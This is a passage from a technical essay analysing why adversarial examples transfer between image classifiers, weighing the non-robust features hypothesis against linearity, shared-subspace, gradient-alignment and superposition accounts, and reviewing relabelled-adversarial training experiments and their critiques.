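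An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 computes a perturbation on the surrogate. This subtracts 0.2y from each of the surrogate's 200 coordinates and leaves the others alone, because the surrogate's gradient there is zero. The target model's average shifts only through the k coordinates in common, so its mean falls from 0.1y to (0.1 − 0.2k/200)y. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the target model's accuracy is

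$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.1 - 0.2\,k/200}{1/\sqrt{200}}\right)$$

| Coordinates in common (k) | Target model's accuracy, budget 0.2 | Target model's accuracy, budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 50 | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 7.9% |
| 150 | 24.0% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Transfer thus increases gradually with the overlap. The models' clean accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate are the same in every row, so neither predicts how well the attack transfers. A larger budget makes up for a smaller overlap. At a budget of 0.2, the models must share 100 coordinates for the target model's accuracy to fall to chance, while at 0.4 they need to share only 50. If they share none, the target's accuracy does not fall to chance at any budget.

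Transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other. If the surrogate averages all 400 coordinates and the target averages only 200 of them, the attack shifts every coordinate the target uses, and the target's accuracy falls to 7.9%. With the roles reversed, the attack shifts only half of the coordinates the target uses, and the target still classifies half of the inputs correctly.

Even complete overlap does not guarantee transfer, because transfer depends on how heavily the target model relies on the features that the attack moves. Ilyas and colleagues add the condition that the target model must use the features "in a similar manner". Suppose the target model averages the same 200 coordinates as the surrogate but also adds 0.1 times the strong coordinate. Its clean accuracy is 94.8%, and the surrogate's perturbation reduces it to 45.0%. If it adds 0.3 times the strong coordinate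 instead, its clean accuracy is 90.0%, and the perturbation only reduces it to 89.8%. This second model has learned every non-robust feature the surrogate has, but these features rarely decide its output.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

Ilyas and colleagues title their discussion of transfer "Transferability can arise from non-robust features". A single clear case is enough to establish this modest claim, whereas defending the stronger claim that all transfer arises this way would require ruling out every other cause. The discussion ends less carefully, saying that transferability "arises when models learn similar brittle features", without the "can". Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that vulnerability may also have other causes, and Engstrom and colleagues later listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. Both statements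 are about vulnerability, and neither directly addresses what else might cause transfer.

In theory, transfer can also arise in other ways. Take the contaminated feature described earlier, which mixes the strong coordinate with the irrelevant z. If two models both use this mixture, an L-infinity perturbation of 0.2 computed on one lowers the accuracy of both from 90% to zero. Transfer is complete, yet almost all of the attack's effect comes from changing z, which predicts nothing. Separately trained models might share this flaw because they have the same architecture, or because they learned the same chance correlations from the same images.

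In the early MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, transfer fell sharply when the second network had been trained on different images. Some of the drop may come from patterns that exist only in one sample of images. But different samples may also lead networks to learn different useful features, and the transfer rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Nakkiran also gave an example of vulnerability in a dataset that, on any reasonable view, has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white images even under L-infinity attacks of size 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test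 image. This vulnerability comes from memorizing noise. Nakkiran did not report whether adversarial examples transfer between two networks trained this way, so the example counts against a strong claim about vulnerability but leaves the claim about transfer open.

Nakkiran's other attacks did not transfer, which Engstrom and colleagues see as further support for the link between transfer and features. This does support the link, but it gives no reason to think that bugs never transfer, because Nakkiran built those attacks specifically to avoid transferring.

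The intermediate claim worth testing is that most transfer of standard attacks between models with standard training is due to non-robust features of the data. The modest claim is too weak to predict anything about how often attacks transfer, and the strong claim is probably false. If the intermediate claim is true, models that did not rely on those features would be much harder to fool with perturbations computed on other models, though some attacks would still transfer.

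### Earlier accounts: linearity

Researchers had proposed other explanations of transfer before 2019. Most are compatible with the hypothesis, but they may only describe the weaknesses two models share, without explaining why the models share them.

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the near-linear behavior of neural networks. In a linear model, any perturbation that points broadly along the loss gradient raises the loss, and it succeeds if the budget is large enough. Adversarial examples therefore fill wide regions of the input space rather than isolated pockets, so an example that fools one model has a good chance of fooling another. This doesn't explain why different models often choose the same wrong class, so they also proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. That classifier ends up with about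 the same weights when trained on different subsets of the data, because learning algorithms generalize.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear account on MNIST, using adversarial examples computed on a deep network. Two shallow models classified the same images. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear, and the other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near certain learned points. When both the deep network and the shallow model were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The linear account predicts a difference in this direction, but Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it does not explain all the mistakes that models share.

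Another of their experiments gives a sense of how much networks share when they differ only in their random seeds. They trained twelve such networks and averaged them into an ensemble. Perturbations computed against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed against a single member gave it 87.9%. At the large budget they used, 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, averaging the networks did little to remove the weaknesses of each one.

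This account comes close to the non-robust features hypothesis. In the worked example, each weak coordinate has a mean of 0.1y, so the best linear classifier on these coordinates gives them all the same positive weight, and a fresh sample would give nearly the same weights. Here, learning similar weights amounts to using the same useful features. The two accounts differ on what the perturbation contains. Goodfellow and colleagues saw adversarial examples as evidence that models had not learned the real concepts behind the labels, and blamed model families that are too linear. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the patterns are real and that the perturbation carries information that would help to classify new images. They also object that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples, since some of them violate it and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

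### Earlier accounts: shared subspaces

Tramèr and colleagues measured how large the region of transferable adversarial examples is by looking for mutually perpendicular perturbations that all fool the same model on the same image. Their method uses the fact that if a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the effect of the best perturbation of the same length, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular perturbations can fool the model. For α = 0.2, the limit is 25.

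On two fully connected MNIST networks, with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per image on the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target model. The often quoted figure of about 25 dimensions comes from this result. Random perturbations drawn from the span of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target model 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred, so the figure of 25 is specific to one pair of simple networks. The budget was also large, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18.

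Tramèr and colleagues suggested that the more dimensions two models' adversarial subspaces have, the more likely they are to intersect. But an MNIST image has 784 dimensions, and two randomly placed subspaces of 44 dimensions each would meet only at the origin. Something other than size must therefore align them. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the shared directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use in a similar way.

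Other measurements in the same work also show the overlap but not its cause. In most of the model pairs compared, including logistic regression paired with a neural network, the decision boundaries lay closer to each other than to the data. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the gap to the other network's boundary was 0.32. When the target model had gone through adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 overshoots both boundaries, which helps explain why large perturbations transfer well even to defended models.

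One experiment comes closer to an explanation because its perturbation doesn't depend on any model. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and shifted every test image along it by an L2 distance of 4, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The correct labels remained obvious to a person, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. The shared weakness comes from a predictive direction in the data, as expected under the hypothesis. However, the convolutional network lost much less accuracy than the others, so models that share the data need not share this weakness to the same degree.

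### Earlier accounts: aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. Over a small enough distance, the target model's loss changes by the dot product of the perturbation and the target model's gradient. Under an L2 budget ε, the best perturbation for the surrogate points along the surrogate's own gradient $\nabla \hat{\ell}$. The target model's loss, with gradient $\nabla \ell$, therefore rises by

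$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla \hat{\ell}^{\top}\,\nabla \ell}{\|\nabla \hat{\ell}\|_2} \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell\|_2$$

The right-hand side is the rise from attacking the target model directly. Dividing the left-hand side by it gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the cosine is the share of the damage that transfers. For the two models that average 200 coordinates each, the cosine is k/200, the share of coordinates they have in common. Quirks of the surrogate also lower the cosine. If the surrogate uses the same 200 coordinates as the target model but also gives an irrelevant coordinate a weight three times the norm of all the other weights together, the cosine is 0.32. Most of the perturbation budget then goes to the irrelevant coordinate.

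The cosine applies to L2 attacks and can be misleading for L-infinity ones. Suppose that the surrogate gives weight 1 to half of the weak coordinates and 0.01 to the other half, and the target model uses only the second half. The cosine is 0.01. But an L-infinity attack moves every coordinate by the full budget, however small its weight, so a perturbation of 0.2 reduces the target model's accuracy to 7.9%, the same as if the two models were identical. Demontis and colleagues note that the measure changes with the norm.

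They tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s, training surrogates and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target model's produced perturbations more similar to those of a direct attack and achieved a larger share of its effect. Both correlations were statistically significant. Transfer also depended on the size of the target model's gradient, which limits how much damage any attack can do, and on how much the surrogate's loss changes when it is trained on a different sample. Surrogates with highly variable losses tended to transfer worse, as expected if part of a surrogate's gradient reflects its particular training images.

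The formula is the most precise of these accounts, but it takes the two gradients as given. It would hold whatever caused them to align, including a flaw that both models happen to have. It can therefore be used to measure the overlap that the hypothesis is meant to explain, but not, on its own, to determine whether that overlap comes from useful features or shared quirks.

### A more recent rival: superposition

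A newer account also traces transfer to the data, but through superposition. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that activating one concept slightly activates others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) derives the best L2 attack on a small linear network of this kind. To change the prediction from class j to class k, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, each in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with the one separating j from k. That evidence has no bearing on whether the label is j or k, and the network mixes it in only because it has too few dimensions to keep the classes apart.

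Correlations in the data influence how a network arranges these directions, so networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar interference. On synthetic data, Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer rates rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in different models converged. Attacks that exploit this interference transfer because the models share it, and they need not reverse any pattern that predicts the intended class. This explanation is a serious rival to the strong claim, though Stevinson and colleagues describe it as a complement to accounts based on the data and say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Its evidence that changing superposition changes robustness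 comes only from toy models, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network.

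## Training on relabelled adversarial images

Shared interference and shared predictive patterns can both make an attack transfer, so we cannot tell which is responsible from transfer rates alone. If a perturbation towards "frog" contains patterns that real frogs also have, a new network should be able to learn something about frogs from it, even though the picture shows another animal. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's intended class.

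### Building the two sets

The procedure starts with a surrogate, a ResNet-50 that has gone through standard training on ordinary images. In the shifted-label set, a CIFAR-10 training photo of a dog goes through these steps:

1. The class after "dog" in CIFAR-10's fixed order is "frog", so "frog" becomes the intended class. (The last class, "truck", wraps round to the first, "airplane".)
2. Targeted PGD perturbs the photo towards "frog" on the surrogate, in 100 steps of length 0.1 with an L2 budget of 0.5.
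3. The result still looks like the same dog, but the surrogate classifies it as a frog.
4. The experimenters store the perturbed image with the label "frog" and leave out the original.

They do this for all 50,000 training images, then train a new network from scratch on the stored pairs alone. They test it on the 10,000 ordinary test images with their correct labels. For Restricted ImageNet the budget is 3, with the same number and length of steps.

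To a person, every label in this set is wrong in a consistent way. Pictures of dogs are all labelled "frog", pictures of deer "dog", and pictures of frogs "horse". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would label a test photo of a frog "horse".

The random-label set differs only in the first step, where the intended class is chosen at random from all ten classes. About one image in ten therefore keeps its own class. These correct labels don't help, because a dog picture is equally likely to get each of the ten labels, so its visible content doesn't predict its label.

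Under the 2019 definitions, the label in the new set should correlate positively with useful non-robust features. Its correlation with robust features should be close to zero in the random-label set and negative in the shifted-label set. Ilyas and colleagues note that the procedure only approximates these conditions, because it must use a trained model as a stand-in for the features.

### Accuracy on clean images

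The new networks classified ordinary test images as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on shifted labels was never given a picture with a label that a person would accept as correct, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still more than four times the 10% expected from guessing.

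The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because dogs make up so much of that dataset. Class frequencies alone cannot explain the 64.4% accuracy. If the classes follow the order in which Ilyas and colleagues list them, the shifted-label set labels dogs as "cat", so a network that always chose the most common training label would predict "cat" and score about 2.5%. But a network that recognized every dog and nothing else would score about 58%. The overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the network learned about the other eight classes. The CIFAR-10 result is clearer because its ten classes are equally common.

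Networks trained on either set are also much less accurate than networks trained in the ordinary way. Some drop is expected. PGD keeps lowering the loss for "frog" after the surrogate already classifies the dog image as a frog, so the frog pattern in the perturbed image may be stronger than in any real frog photo. A network trained on the exaggerated pattern may fail to recognise the ordinary one. The perturbations also contain only the frog features this one surrogate had learned.

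### Why shifted labels are the stricter test

With random labels, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack can create a slight correlation. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attack can change by at most 0.1. Pushing the feature 0.1 towards the assigned label raises its average agreement with the label from zero to 0.1, and a network could learn from this to recognize real cats. With shifted labels, the same push only raises the agreement from −1 to −0.9, so a network that used the feature would learn it backwards and do worse on the original test images. Accuracy above chance on those images therefore can't come from robust features.

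The earlier example with 401 numbers has two classes, so shifting the label reverses it, and the assigned label is t = −y. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.2 adds 0.2t to every number. This moves the mean of each weak coordinate from 0.1y, which is −0.1t, to 0.1t, the same as in a clean input of class t. The strong coordinate keeps its sign, so it points away from t 90% of the time.

Suppose a new model trains on these inputs and weights the weak coordinates and the sign of the strong coordinate by the evidence each gives about the label. It will give the strong coordinate a negative weight, which is wrong for clean data, but the weak coordinates outweigh it. The model classifies 93.3% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 98.8% for the best model trained on clean data.

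If the weak coordinates instead had mean zero in both classes, and the surrogate relied on them by accident, the new model would still learn to use them. On clean inputs they would add only noise, while the strong coordinate would push predictions toward the wrong class. The model's accuracy would be 41.3%, below chance.

### Controls

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both sets with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Small perturbations seldom change this model's prediction, so they should contain few non-robust features of the intended class. They also tested the networks trained on shifted labels against a second version of the CIFAR-10 test set, in which every image has the label of the next class. A network does well on this version if it has learned the rule "what looks like a dog is a frog".

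| Surrogate that made the set | Random-label set, correct test labels | Shifted-label set, correct test labels | Shifted-label set, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial training | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With the robust surrogate, the network trained on shifted labels learned the shifted labelling, as a person would. It gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of test images and the correct one for 5.8%, which is below chance. The relabelling procedure alone thus produces the opposite of the main experiment's result, so the good clean accuracy there depends on what the standard surrogate puts into the images. Accuracy with random labels was 25.2%, well above chance, which suggests that traces of robust features had leaked into that set.

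With the standard surrogate, the network followed the non-robust features far more often than the robust ones. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the nine other classes, about 6.3% of its predictions would have landed on the shifted label. The actual figure was 16.2%, so the network had also learned to some extent to link robust features to the shifted label. Engstrom and colleagues read the comparison as a measure of how much networks prefer non-robust to robust features. But it applies to the shifted-label set, where PGD may have made the non-robust features unusually strong, and it doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on each kind.

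Ilyas and colleagues reported all of these accuracies at the end of training because they had no valid way to decide when to stop. Experimenters usually hold back some training data and stop when accuracy on it peaks. Here the held-back images would have the same wrong labels, so a network that had learned the backwards rule would score well on them. For the sets made with the robust model, accuracy on the correct labels fell as training went on, so stopping earlier would have made the control figures somewhat higher.

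Tuning raises a similar problem. Ilyas and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and data augmentation, and any choice guided by the clean test images would inflate the measured accuracy. They therefore also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built to resemble the original. The network trained on shifted labels scored 44% on both sets. The one trained on random labels scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, about eight points lower than on the original. Ordinary classifiers also lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the networks trained on relabelled images did better there than the usual relation between scores on the two test sets predicts. Overfitting to the test set is therefore an unlikely explanation for these networks' accuracy.

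### Replications

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. Their networks reached 62.0% accuracy after training on random labels and 33.4% after training on shifted labels. The random-label result is almost identical to the 2019 one, but the shifted-label result is ten points lower. The 2026 experiments used mainly L-infinity attacks, so the difference may not be due to chance alone. Both results are still far above the 10% expected from guessing, but the exact accuracy on shifted labels shouldn't be given much weight.

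Other experiments based on the same idea have produced quite different accuracies. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) report in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* that networks trained only on wrongly labelled images reached clean accuracies of 92% on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 77% on CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes, so all three accuracies are well above chance. The effect therefore occurs with handwritten digits and clothing as well as photographs of animals and vehicles. However, these images are all small, and Restricted ImageNet remains the main evidence from larger ones.

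### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Theoretical work has since explained why this kind of training can succeed, at least for simple networks. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for a very long time on images that are nearly at right angles to one another. Such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary. It classifies an input z by the sign of

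$$f(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

where the x are the training images, the y are their labels, the λ are positive weights and the angle brackets denote a dot product. In other words, the network adds up how much z resembles each training image, counting one class as positive and the other as negative.

The best L2 attack on this boundary moves every image in the same direction, the weighted sum of all the training images with their signs, and only the intended class decides whether it moves forwards or backwards. The perturbation may look like noise, but it is a blend of the training data. A second network, trained on the perturbed images with their assigned labels t, has the boundary

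$$f_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \epsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\left\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

with new weights λ′. The left-hand term comes from the visible pictures and their wrong labels. The right-hand term comes from the perturbations and always has the sign of the original network's answer. If the labels are random, the contributions to the left-hand term mostly cancel. For a test input that resembles many training images a little, the left-hand term is at most of order d/N and the right-hand one of order d/√N, where d is the number of input values and N the number of images. With enough images, the perturbations win. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images, for which the wrong labels can still decide the answer.

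Reversed labels don't cancel in this way, and Kumano and colleagues could analyse them only by also assuming that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. The mathematical support is therefore weakest for the stricter of the two experiments, where that assumption is part of what the experiment is meant to establish.

Another version of the experiment adds the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. This removes any chance that, for example, a frog picture relabelled "horse" has a real horse in the background. The theory predicts that a network trained on such noise will classify natural images well without having trained on any, and its agreement with the original network is closer than that of a network trained on perturbed photographs.

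The requirement that images be nearly perpendicular is severe, because the precise condition forces the training images to be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than there are input values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, so it can't satisfy this. The paper on wide two-layer networks removes the condition by assuming a hidden layer so wide that training barely changes any single parameter. Under that assumption, the result holds for any data, and a perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder of limited size. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, and for CIFAR-10 that square is already about 9.4 million before other factors. In experiments on artificial Gaussian data, though, about 100 hidden units were enough.

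The two networks then provably give the same answer for any input that lies far enough from the boundaries of two simplified functions, one for each network, and that both functions assign to the same class. The theorem thus reduces the question to whether two explicit formulas agree, which still has to be checked for each dataset.

Both theories prove that a new network will reproduce the original network's answers, whether or not those answers are right. They explain how class information enters a perturbation and how a new network learns it. They don't distinguish fragile patterns from robust ones, and the paper on perpendicular images explicitly sets that question aside.

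### Which premises the results support

The argument for transfer starts from the premise that the data contain useful non-robust features. The shifted-label result directly supports this premise for features that a ResNet-50 can learn, because a network trained on those perturbations classified new, unperturbed images far better than chance. The result also directly supports the premise that standard attacks such as PGD change these features.

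The results also give some support to the premise that standard training leads a network to use fragile patterns. PGD follows the surrogate's gradient, so the surrogate must have been sensitive to the patterns that PGD changed. The new network then learned those patterns, even though a rule based on visible content would have fit the shifted-label set equally well. However, the results do not show exactly how much either network relies on these patterns in ordinary classification.

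These accuracies give almost no support to the premise that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features. The new network learned patterns that the surrogate had already learned, and the labels made those patterns predictive. This shows that a second network can learn the surrogate's features, but not that it would have learned them from ordinary images, which contain many other useful patterns.

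The results also don't show how much of a perturbation consists of predictive patterns. In Nakkiran's example of the dog perturbed towards "airplane", a new network could learn something about airplanes from the added blue alone, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the surrogate's quirks contributed to the attack's success.

### The robustified set

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer for a training image x. Starting from a different, randomly chosen training image, they changed the pixels by gradient descent (1,000 steps on CIFAR-10) until the activations came close to those for x. They gave the resulting image the correct label of x. Features that the robust network does not use should mostly stay as they were in the starting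 image, and so be unrelated to the label. They then used standard training to train a new network on this "robustified" set.

The table compares training on relabelled adversarial images with the two usual kinds of training. The 2019 results are for L2 budgets, and the 2026 results, from the replication by Crawford and colleagues, are for L-infinity budgets.

| Training | 2019: clean | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 | 2026: clean | L-infinity 3/255 | L-infinity 8/255 |
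|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At small budgets, changing only the training data made networks from standard training much more robust. Ilyas and colleagues also built a set in the same way from a standard network, and a network trained on it had 87.7% clean accuracy but only 0.8% at an L2 budget of 0.25. The robustness therefore came from the robust network's features, not from the way the set was built. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that no part of standard training, such as the optimizer or the architecture, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset. This conclusion depends on the budget, because at 8/255, which allows a much larger change than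 the L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on the robustified set was almost as vulnerable as one trained on the original images.

In 2019, networks trained on a robustified set were already much less robust than adversarially trained ones. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of this gap by testing a network trained on a robustified set, under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, on three kinds of images. It correctly classified 77.3% of the robustified images it had trained on, 62.5% of new robustified images and 48.3% of ordinary test images. Roughly half of the drop comes from unfamiliar images and half from the difference between robustified and ordinary ones.

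*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* took the gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. The remaining vulnerability might come from adversarial bugs, which are attacks that exploit a quirk of one trained model. Crawford and colleagues tested this by training four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how far the average output of these four networks moved between the original image and the perturbed one, relative to the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks hardly reacted, which they took as the mark of a bug. A score near 1 means that the output changed about as much as it would for a real image of the other class.

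At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robustified set scored below 0.1. Most of the attacks therefore seemed to move features, and Crawford and colleagues concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. To check this, they built another set of images from the network's activations. These images looked like their starting images, as they do when the activations come from a standard network. Activations from a robust network produce images that resemble their labels.

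Their explanation is that robust features partly consist of useful non-robust ones. Pixels that reproduce a robust network's activations can also contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and standard training can learn these. On this view, features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset, so selecting images can't guarantee which features a new network will learn. Adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile patterns throughout. The gap also appeared on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where training on the robustified set gave 12.7% accuracy at 8/255 and adversarial training gave 63.2%.

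The explanation is plausible, but the score behind it assumes that any attack affecting several similar networks uses features of the data. An attack on a flaw that the networks share would also get a high score. The images built from the network's activations don't depend on this assumption, but Crawford and colleagues compared them only by eye.

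## Other explanations of the relabelling result

Networks trained on relabelled adversarial images classify clean photographs far better than chance, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features that the attack adds to each image. However, the attack may also add traces of robust features. Or the new network may be copying the surrogate, in which case its accuracy reflects the surrogate more than the photographs. A later objection is that the non-robust features are useful only to networks trained with labels.

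### Robust feature leakage

When the labels are random, an attack can shift robust features slightly towards the assigned label, and a new network can learn from these shifts. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy a network could gain this way.

In principle, a small amount of leakage alone could produce high clean accuracy after training on a random-label set, as the example with 401 numbers shows. Suppose the assigned label t is random, and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.2 adds 0.2t to the strong coordinate, which is otherwise 1 or −1. The coordinate keeps its sign, which matches t only half the time, but the average of t times the coordinate rises from zero to 0.2. A linear classifier trained on this coordinate alone therefore gives it a small positive weight. Only the sign of the weight matters on clean inputs, so the classifier is right 90% of the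 time, the most this coordinate allows. With reversed labels (t = −y), the average is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the weight is negative and clean accuracy is 10%.

Goh looked for leakage in the CIFAR-10 sets as follows:

1. He trained a linear classifier to be robust. It computes ten scores, one per class, each a weighted sum of the pixel values, and he used these scores as his features.
2. He checked that the scores were robust, which for linear functions takes only a calculation. Within an L2 distance of 0.25, each score stays useful for its class, and the classifier's answer stays the same for at least 80% of test images.
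3. He trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, giving it only these ten scores.
4. He tested it on the ordinary test images.

The new classifier scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set. Goh concluded that robust features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on the random-label set. He found no leakage in the shifted-label set, for which he gives a total accuracy of 44%.

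The 44% matches the CIFAR-10 result for shifted labels (43.7%), but the 88% does not match the result for random labels. Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for random labels on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Goh probably copied the figure from the wrong column, since his features and test images both came from CIFAR-10. With the 63.3% figure, robust features could account for 37% of the accuracy, not the 27% he stated. If we count only accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing, they could account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter.

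Goh called his figure of 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep robust network might extract more from the same images than ten linear scores can. But the figure measures the accuracy that robust features could supply, which may be more than they contributed. The network that scored 63.3% may have classified the same test images correctly using non-robust features. We therefore can't subtract 23.5 from 63.3 and call the remainder the contribution of non-robust features.

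The distance of 0.25 is also only half the budget of the attack that made the sets. A score that is robust at 0.25 might be reversible at 0.5, and then Goh would be counting a non-robust feature, as the hypothesis defines it, as leakage. The shifted-label result makes this unlikely. If the attack had reversed the scores, the linear classifier would have learned the right association and its accuracy would have been above 10%. Its accuracy was below 10%, so the scores still pointed mostly to the original class.

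Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point and replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-label set. They still consider the random-label set useful as evidence that PGD changes features of the data and that models can learn from images whose labels look wrong to people. Goh thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy on shifted labels.

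The argument therefore rests on the shifted-label result, which varies more across datasets and attacks than the random-label result. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment on three datasets with three kinds of attack, including one that changes only a few pixels. They drew the random labels from the nine wrong classes, so no image kept its original label. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

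| Dataset | L2, random | L2, shifted | L-infinity, random | L-infinity, shifted | Few pixels, random | Few pixels, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% | 10.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% | 54.9% | 16.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks did better than chance in every column. On MNIST, accuracy under the L-infinity attack fell from 89.1% with random labels to 10.3% with shifted labels, which is about chance. Under the few-pixel attack, the network trained on shifted MNIST labels got almost everything wrong, as it would if it had learned to give each visible digit its shifted label. We can't tell from these accuracies how much of the drop comes from losing the leakage and how much from the visible content becoming misleading. But the MNIST results show that high accuracy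 with random labels is a poor predictor of accuracy on the stricter test with shifted labels.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the relabelling experiments are an indirect form of distillation, in which a new model is trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Because the labels come from a trained model, they carry information about it, and a new network can recover some of what that model learned even if every label is wrong.

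To show that this does not depend on adversarial perturbations, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He ran it on all 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, and labelled each unaltered image with the model's wrong answer. A new ResNet-18 trained on this set alone reached 49.7% on the original test set. The shifted-label set gave only 43.7%, despite having more than twice as many images.

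He then used images from a different task. He labelled the Fashion-MNIST training images with a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy, so a picture of a dress might be labelled "8". Another network trained only on these images and labels scored 91.04% on real digits, and 94.5% when Wallace first rescaled the clothing images to match the brightness statistics of MNIST.

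Engstrom and colleagues explained Wallace's results with the example of a moderately accurate model that might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore call a horse on grass a frog. A network trained on this mistake also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify new images because the association is often right. They pointed out that their own experiments work even when the new network has a different architecture from the surrogate, so it cannot be recovering the surrogate's weights. It must instead be learning features from the surrogate, which they said is precisely their hypothesis.

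Engstrom and colleagues also argued against a stronger version of distillation, in which training on enough inputs labelled consistently with a model would recover that model. This is nearly true for a linear classifier, because slightly more labelled points than input values can fix the boundary. Deep networks can represent far more functions, and Engstrom and colleagues note that Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt (2018) could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran's adversarial bugs are another counterexample, because their labels also matched the attacked model's predictions, but training on them did not recover that model's behaviour on clean images.

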